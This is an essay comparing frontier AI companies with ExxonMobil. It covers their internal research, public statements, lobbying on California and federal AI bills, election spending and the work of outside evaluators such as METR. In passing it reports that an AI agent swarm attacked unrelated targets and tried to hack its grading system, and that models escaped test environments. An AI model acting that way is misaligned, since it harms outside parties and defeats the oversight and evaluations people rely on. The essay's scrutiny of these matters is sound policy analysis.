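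Their better examples come from Meta, and concern social media and virtual reality more than AI models. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and headsets, and gave the US Congress internal documents to support this. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had earlier leaked internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health.

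These cases give some support to the idea that staff can make a company more transparent, since employees did eventually make the research public. But they had to do it without the company's approval, and people leak only what they are willing to risk their careers to expose. The known leaks don't show how much research remains hidden. If lawyers did discourage data collection, some harms would also have gone undocumented, leaving nothing to leak.

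Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her, and she has said the same, but Google described her departure as a resignation. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers by Google DeepMind fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite press reports that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons. They add that it was also moving from pure research towards building products, which would reduce publication even if its rules on publishing stayed the same. Neither explanation would show that the company was hiding dangers. But a rule meant to protect trade secrets can delay a safety paper if the paper describes how the model works.

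Approved research can also be slanted by choices that look technical. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards of proof in different studies of Meta's platforms. In one study of benefits to users' wellbeing, Meta's researchers accepted results that would arise by chance up to 10% of the time. In a study of the 2020 US election that Meta carried out with outside academics, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Taken alone, that result would arise by chance 1.5% of the time. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which makes false alarms more likely. Correcting for this raised the 1.5% to 7.6%, above the usual 5% limit, so they did not count the effect as significant.

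The election researchers were right to make the correction and would have deserved criticism for leaving it out. But the same result would have passed the looser standard used for benefits, and someone who read only one of the papers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Withholding findings can also protect the public. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, since attackers could use both. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they were moving their own systems to newer standards sooner than planned.

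The companies told the public that a problem existed and that they were keeping the details secret. With Exxon's restricted primer, by contrast, people outside the company did not know that information was being withheld. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had no stake in the companies' claim, also checked it. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and likewise saw no immediate threat.

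A company could use the same justification to hide something merely embarrassing, and most readers couldn't tell. Outside reviewers can help if they can see the missing parts. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, METR (2026) received the original, compared the two and judged the redactions against four criteria. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's review gives readers a better reason to trust the redactions than the company's word, but it depends on Anthropic being willing to share the original.

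## What AI developers tell the public and lobby for

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. ExxonMobil's chief executives admitted far less about the dangers of oil while the company was running ads that cast doubt on climate science. But a company can acknowledge a danger and still resist rules about it. OpenAI, Google and Meta have opposed important safety bills, and Anthropic has privately proposed a federal law that many safety advocates consider weak. OpenAI's president and some of its investors have also paid for election campaigns against strict regulation.

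### A test taken from the Exxon record

In their advertisements, Mobil and later ExxonMobil cast doubt on published science, left some awkward points out and argued that emission limits would cost too much. These tactics did not all mislead readers equally, so it helps to put a separate question to an AI company about each:

1. **Denial.** Does the company tell the public that a risk is unreal or unproven when its own researchers have reported it?
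2. **Silence.** Does it leave the risk out of the speeches, advertisements and interviews that reach people who aren't specialists?
3. **Opposition.** Does it accept the risk and still oppose binding rules?

A company that denies a danger or stays silent about it keeps voters from learning about it. If the company acknowledges the danger and opposes regulation, voters may be left unprotected, but they at least know what the argument is about and can judge the company's reasons.

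As with Exxon, it would be unfair to count reasonable doubt as denial. Nobody has established how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so an executive who calls the chance tiny is not contradicting a finding. But an executive who said that models never escape from their test environments would be contradicting one, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported such escapes.

The table applies the test to four companies. SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025.

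| Company | What its leaders say about the risk | Positions on bills | Political money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei says AI could do catastrophic damage and must slow down | Cautiously favoured SB 1047 once amended; backed SB 53; drafted a federal bill that critics call weak | Pledged $20 million to a group that supports safety rules | Accepts the risk and supports some binding rules |
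| OpenAI | Sam Altman has warned of extinction and welcomed Amodei's call to slow down | Opposed SB 1047; wants to stop states passing their own AI laws | Its president is a leading donor to a network that favours light regulation | Accepts the risk but opposes some binding rules |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis has warned of extinction and backed Amodei's call | Its parent company, Google, opposed SB 1047 | Google is among the largest spenders on lobbying | Accepts the risk, while Google opposes some binding rules |
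| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg mentions safety concerns briefly; his former chief AI scientist dismissed the extinction risk | Opposed SB 1047 | Among the largest spenders on lobbying; has set up its own political committee | Says little about catastrophic risk and opposes some binding rules |

None of the four is a clear case of denial. Meta comes closest, but the evidence on Meta is thin.

### What the chief executives say

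In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Amodei has since become much more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at his own company.

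Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but it did not commit to slowing down on its own.

Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hassabis also agreed, within hours. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement among the major developers. Agreeing with an essay requires very little of a developer, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed the message of a July letter in which employees of AI companies asked for government help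 to pace development, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training, and would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would serve its own interests.

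Exxon's executives had little to gain by exaggerating climate change, but AI executives might gain by exaggerating the power of AI. Dire warnings make the product sound impressive, and expensive safety rules are harder on small competitors. Karpf observes that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company led the race, prepared to sell shares to the public and boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself, and he accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

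Amodei's essay is also much more alarming than his company's technical reports. In a system card from the same month, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The two statements are compatible, because the card covered an existing model and Amodei was writing about more capable systems that any developer might build. At Exxon, by contrast, Lee Raymond's speeches were more reassuring than the papers his scientists wrote.

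Altman's tone has varied more. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of AI companies' contradictions compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes his remark that if AI goes badly it could mean "lights out for all of us". It contrasts this with later statements that his worst fear was the effect on industry, and that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would change the world "much less than we think". His response to Amodei suggests that he has not kept to this later position, which would have moved OpenAI towards silence about the worst risks.

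Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", in a short letter mostly about its benefits. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." LeCun had held this view for years and argued for it openly with other scientists, so his remark is a poor parallel to advertising that contradicts a company's own research. Still, a reader who heard only from Meta would have thought the danger much less serious than one who heard from its competitors.

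### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a developer over serious harm or an imminent threat of it.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for major changes, including removing the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. After legislators adopted many of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models,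 whether or not they were put to risky uses.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California should guard against catastrophes, and a year later he signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed comparable European or federal arrangements.

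SB 53 was easier for companies to accept because it mostly requires disclosure, and the more open developers were already doing much of that. It also helps employees who push for transparency, since their employer can no longer quietly stop publishing its safety plans. But SB 53 gives the state no power to require a shutdown, and neither do the AI bills Newsom signed in 2026, according to IAPP. One of those bills sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029.

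### The fight over state laws

OpenAI's argument for federal rules leads to preempting state laws. Preemption can replace weak state rules with a strong national one, or remove state rules and put little or nothing in their place.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting national safety rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to approve the ban, and that INCOMPAS, a trade association all four belonged to, was arguing for it. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* credits the defeat to worker and consumer advocates' argument that states would lose tools they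 were already using.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would take away states' power to regulate AI development for three years. In exchange, developers would have to be open about frontier models, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and deal with independent verification organisations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists greater uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons.

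Not all safety advocates welcomed the bipartisan draft. One group said it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, thought it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

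A week later Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. OpenAI has pushed harder to stop states from passing their own AI laws. *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (TechCentral.ie, 2026), an AFP news report, describes this as the industry's top legislative priority and OpenAI as actively pursuing it.

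### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. In October Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explain how the government could block a dangerous model under Anthropic's version:

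1. The Commerce Department would have to identify a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
2. The department would then petition a federal court. It would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found.
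3. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, said the draft did not direct the court to consider how the public might suffer if the model stayed available. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make frontier models harder to restrict than they are under existing law.

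The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. A month before the leak, Amodei had warned of a swarm that might take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. The damage he described would be hundreds of times the $1 billion threshold. But a judge might well decide that a danger 6 to 12 months away was not imminent, and the model might already be in use by the time the danger became imminent.

The draft also let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have set licensing requirements. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Both bills would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI, so preemption alone does not explain why critics preferred the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also praised parts of Anthropic's draft, such as its provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

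According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that the draft put into legal language a policy framework it had been promoting since June. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also wrote that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to turn into law. Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and finds it inadequate. In his view, circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company would settle for.

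Cimino's explanation is plausible, and the November outline, which came after the criticism, went further than the draft. But the draft gives some reason to check Anthropic's private lobbying against its essays, and the public could do that only because somebody leaked the draft. Most inside lobbying leaves little for outsiders to read. It is no more visible when a company's staff publish research, and few researchers would see a draft bill before a politician did.

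### Lobbyists and other paid influence

More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, up 170% from three years earlier, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen that TechCentral.ie reports. Many of them must represent businesses that only use AI or worry about it. The count also includes both lobbyists who want stricter rules and lobbyists who want weaker ones, so it is a better measure of how important the subject has become than of what AI developers want.

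In federal filings for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. These sums cover every subject, and Meta lobbies on a good deal besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their Washington operations quickly since then, though TechCentral.ie reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft still dominate. In Europe, the technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying in 2025, 55% more than in 2021.

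Companies also try to influence opinion directly. OpenAI has bought TBPN, an American talk show about technology, and AFP describes the purchase as a way to shape the narrative. Owning a programme gives a company more control than buying space in The New York Times one advertisement at a time, as Mobil did, but the purchase is not evidence of what the presenters will tell viewers about risk.

In August 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks by AI. They asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to help hospitals and water utilities get defensive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch of Public Citizen replied that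 if the threat was serious enough to need urgent government action, it also called for binding rules on the companies creating it. He accused the signatories of paying lobbyists to weaken or block such rules.

In his statement, Branch names no bills and treats companies with different records as one group. But he identifies a gap in the letter, at least as Common Dreams describes it. The signatories admitted the danger and asked for public money to deal with it, some of which would probably be spent on their own products.

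### Money in the 2026 elections

Money from the AI industry also went into the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and Public First, which favours stronger safeguards.

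The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the network aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Brockman helps run OpenAI, so voters could reasonably count his donation as evidence of what the company's leaders want, even though it did not come from the company itself.

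Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending the company's money on elections. This restriction may have limited effect, because Anthropic's gift can pay for the group's other work and free up its other money for campaigns.

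The largest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which wanted stronger rules, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and shared much of Bores's position.

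After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, for a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Her Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

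*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. In such a year, many of the Republicans the super PACs backed would have lost regardless of who funded their advertisements.

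AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million, about twice what ExxonMobil gave over 26 years to organisations that Supran classes as denying climate change. But much of the AI money came from people who wanted more regulation. The totals also don't show what the advertisements told voters. Finding that out would take a content analysis like the one Supran and Oreskes did on the oil companies.

Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not answer Sledge's request for comment. Meta set up its own super PAC in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and Axios reported that the company would put tens of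 millions of dollars into it.

### Two attempts to catalogue AI industry influence

Researchers from Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon have compared the AI industry's methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. They collected 100 news stories published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found that the stories contained 249 cases fitting 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which regulators come to serve companies instead of the public. The University of Edinburgh describes the results in *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

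One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", especially claims that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. Another was "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of privacy, copyright, labour and competition law. The researchers also found lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs, and retaliation against whistleblowers.

The study usefully catalogues methods, but it can't show how often companies use them. Journalists write more about conflict than about routine meetings, and one would expect the most lobbying around the four political events the study covers. The categories also assume part of the conclusion. Some regulations do stifle innovation, and an executive who says so may be sincere and correct. The researchers say they cannot establish that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence.

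ControlAI campaigns on the dangers of AI, and it picked its examples because they looked like contradictions, so they are not a representative sample. Parts of its page appear to date from 2024, judging by company valuations such as $18.4 billion for Anthropic. Several entries set Amodei's warnings beside Anthropic's early lobbying on SB 1047, including its request that the state penalise companies only after a catastrophe. Anthropic did make that request, but before Amodei gave the amended bill qualified support.

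Even so, ControlAI's entries on Anthropic include no accusation that the company told the public AI is safe. Most describe the company acknowledging the danger while opposing a rule. ControlAI would surely have listed an outright denial if it had found one, so the list is stronger evidence against denial by Anthropic than ControlAI probably intended.

### Reasons for opposing a bill

Companies that acknowledge the risk give several reasons for opposing bills. One is that state laws conflict. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. A company can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours, so these two rules add work but don't contradict each other. The argument would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited, or if dozens of states wanted separate audits of the same model.

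Another reason is competition with China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei argues against a pause because authoritarian states could take the lead. This is a serious objection to rules that would slow only American companies, but a much weaker one to publishing safety plans or reporting incidents, which take little time away from research. Anthropic also says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which would leave some room for caution.

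People can also oppose a bill because it is badly written. Bullock opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft even though he liked its safety rules and does not deny that AI is dangerous. Amodei opposed the 2025 ban on state laws because he thought the risks were real. A vote or letter against a bill therefore shows little about what someone believes about the risk, unless they explain their reasons.

A company's explanation for opposing a bill could still be a pretext. One test is whether the company names changes that would satisfy it and then supports the bill once legislators make them. Anthropic more or less did this with SB 1047. Altman's record is harder to interpret. In 2023 he told the Senate that he favoured a federal agency to license powerful models, and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval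 before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, and he has since welcomed Amodei's plan to slow down. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying which federal restrictions it would accept, in enough detail for Congress to write them into a bill.

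## How far the comparison between Exxon and AI developers holds

Most of the differences between Exxon and today's frontier AI companies favour the AI companies. The press reports their findings quickly, and several of their chief executives warn about the same dangers as their researchers. But scientists could study the climate without Exxon's help, whereas outsiders depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which partly offsets this dependence, though both companies can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports.

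### Audience, message and authors

Few people outside the field read Exxon's papers, judging by their citations, and probably few read a 200-page system card from start to finish. But reporters follow what AI companies publish. Axios covered Anthropic's break-ins the day the company disclosed them, whereas Exxon's 1985 forecast had been public for almost 30 years before Inside Climate News made the company's research widely known. Reporters also pick the better stories. A model that hacks a stranger's computer is a better story than one that has become slightly worse at handling requests about surveillance, so readers may know a lot about some risks and nothing about others.

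The companies' leaders differ even more. Lee Raymond cast doubt on the science that Exxon's researchers had published, while Dario Amodei's essays are more alarming than Anthropic's system cards. The comparison fails here, at least for now. But Exxon began campaigning against climate science only after governments began seriously discussing limits on fossil fuels. It is encouraging that AI companies have already fought several bills without denying the risk, but none of those bills threatened their business as much as deep emission cuts threatened Exxon's. Nobody knows how AI executives would talk about risk if Congress were about to pass a law that did.

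The number of authors matters less than one might expect, because Exxon let its main author publish and told the public something else. Haroon Kheshgi co-wrote most of Exxon's papers, so the company's published research depended heavily on him. AI safety research has many authors, who often change employers, and a company would find it much harder to silence them all. That makes study and publication more secure, but Exxon managed both without a large group of authors.

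### What outsiders can check without the company

If Exxon had published nothing, the world would still have had good forecasts of global warming, because university and government scientists were making equally accurate ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the situation with technology companies is different, and compare it to one in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

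Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from social media. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to study its platforms. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics waited almost two years for a large dataset from Meta, and published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

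A released AI model is easier to study than a social network. Anyone can pay to use one, ask it the same question a thousand times and publish the answers. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the universities produced more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies. So comparing AI companies to an oil industry that owned all the climate data goes too far for released models, though it fits much better for unreleased models, training methods and records of what users do.

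Mowshowitz (2026), for example, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks that argument is untenable once the company's internal models are included. Including them also raises the estimated speed of recent progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

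Exxon's scientists mostly confirmed what others could find out for themselves, but some facts about AI will stay unknown unless someone inside a company reveals them. Openness among staff is therefore more valuable at an AI company than it was at Exxon, and misleading statements are harder to catch.

### Embedded evaluators and who controls their reports

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show this material to embedded evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and what evidence they could.

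Six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, were the first outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic. The company gave them equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

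OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Delays could matter a lot, because a report published months after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

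METR has worked under several sets of terms this year. Four companies took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August report under an agreement that predated the October terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

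| Work | What METR could see | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies | Their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning | Redaction | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
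| Assessment of research speed | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redaction of anything not public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but removed nothing from it. It removed far more from the assessment of its research, presumably because METR had seen much more information that competitors would want. So an evaluator's formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

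For that last assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. They also guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Readers can see the benchmark scores behind part of this, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

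The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

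METR's access still exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote in private. The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

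The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the company's own doubt, and "about 2" would have been more informative. Exxon's scientists were also franker in internal documents, which the public waited decades to read. In the AI company's case, an outsider read the private version and described the difference within about three months. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

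In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not, because METR is too small and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its government supervisors.

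The November assessment gives Gyges some support. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. So the ease of changing employers, which makes company researchers hard to silence, can also compromise outside reviewers. METR itself disclosed the job offer, and noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

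On the other hand, METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it published a conclusion about the warning threshold that the company probably did not want. No outsider had comparable access to Exxon in the 1990s. METR can therefore check what Anthropic says, but only for as long as Anthropic wants it to. Mowshowitz credits the company for allowing the assessment and backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the rest. ExxonMobil's later internal records were also disclosed under legal compulsion.

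### What staff did besides publishing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Exxon's scientists are not known to have published a similar appeal. When Roger Cohen, one of those scientists, eventually wrote for the public, he argued against mainstream climate science.

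The letter may have influenced the companies. Within about seven weeks, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which closely echoed the letter's title, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably. A chief executive who knows that many employees want a slowdown can call for one without worrying that they will leave in protest.

But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's message, so it is hard to tell whether the employees were leading the companies or following them. Recent events could also explain both the letter and the essay. OpenAI had disclosed its models' escape from a test environment a week before the letter appeared, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents two days after. The employees also addressed their request to the government, and a company can easily support a demand made of someone else. The campaign against Project Maven was a much better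 test of staff power, because Google's employees were asking their own management to give something up. Knowing whether the July letter changed anyone's mind would require an inside account of how the executives reached their decisions.

The letter reached people who would never read a technical paper, and its signatories did not have to leak anything or resign. But like Jan Leike's statement when he left OpenAI, it contained no test results.

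### What the public believes

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, reports that 64% hold this view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

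If AI companies have been trying to reassure the American public, they have failed. The climate case was different, since most Americans still underestimated scientists' agreement in 2017. But the polls do not show that the companies' papers caused the concern about AI. People also worry about their jobs and about data centres near their homes. They hear warnings from chief executives, politicians and films, so they could fear extinction without knowing anything that system cards report.

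International differences also suggest that the papers are not the main cause. A 32-country Ipsos survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Anyone with an internet connection can read the same system cards, so access to them can't explain the difference. Local news coverage of them might.

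Researchers could test the effect of publication directly by asking people about specific findings before and after a company publishes them, or by showing the findings to only some participants, as psychologists have done with messages about climate science. It would be harder to decide what counts as a correct belief. Climate researchers could compare people's estimates with a known level of agreement among scientists, but no comparable figure exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

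### Asking for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that an industry can delay regulation by demanding more evidence than anyone could yet have. It finds the same pattern in earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. The paper prints three quotations with the subject removed and invites readers to guess the source. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the third from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

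The quotations sound alike, but the same sentence can be reasonable in one year and misleading ten years later. Under Supran and Oreskes's reasonable doubt filter, doubt about the human cause of warming would not have counted against Exxon in 1990, but it did count against ExxonMobil in 2004. Since the chance of an AI catastrophe is still unknown, asking for evidence about AI today is more like asking for evidence about global warming in 1982 than in 2004.

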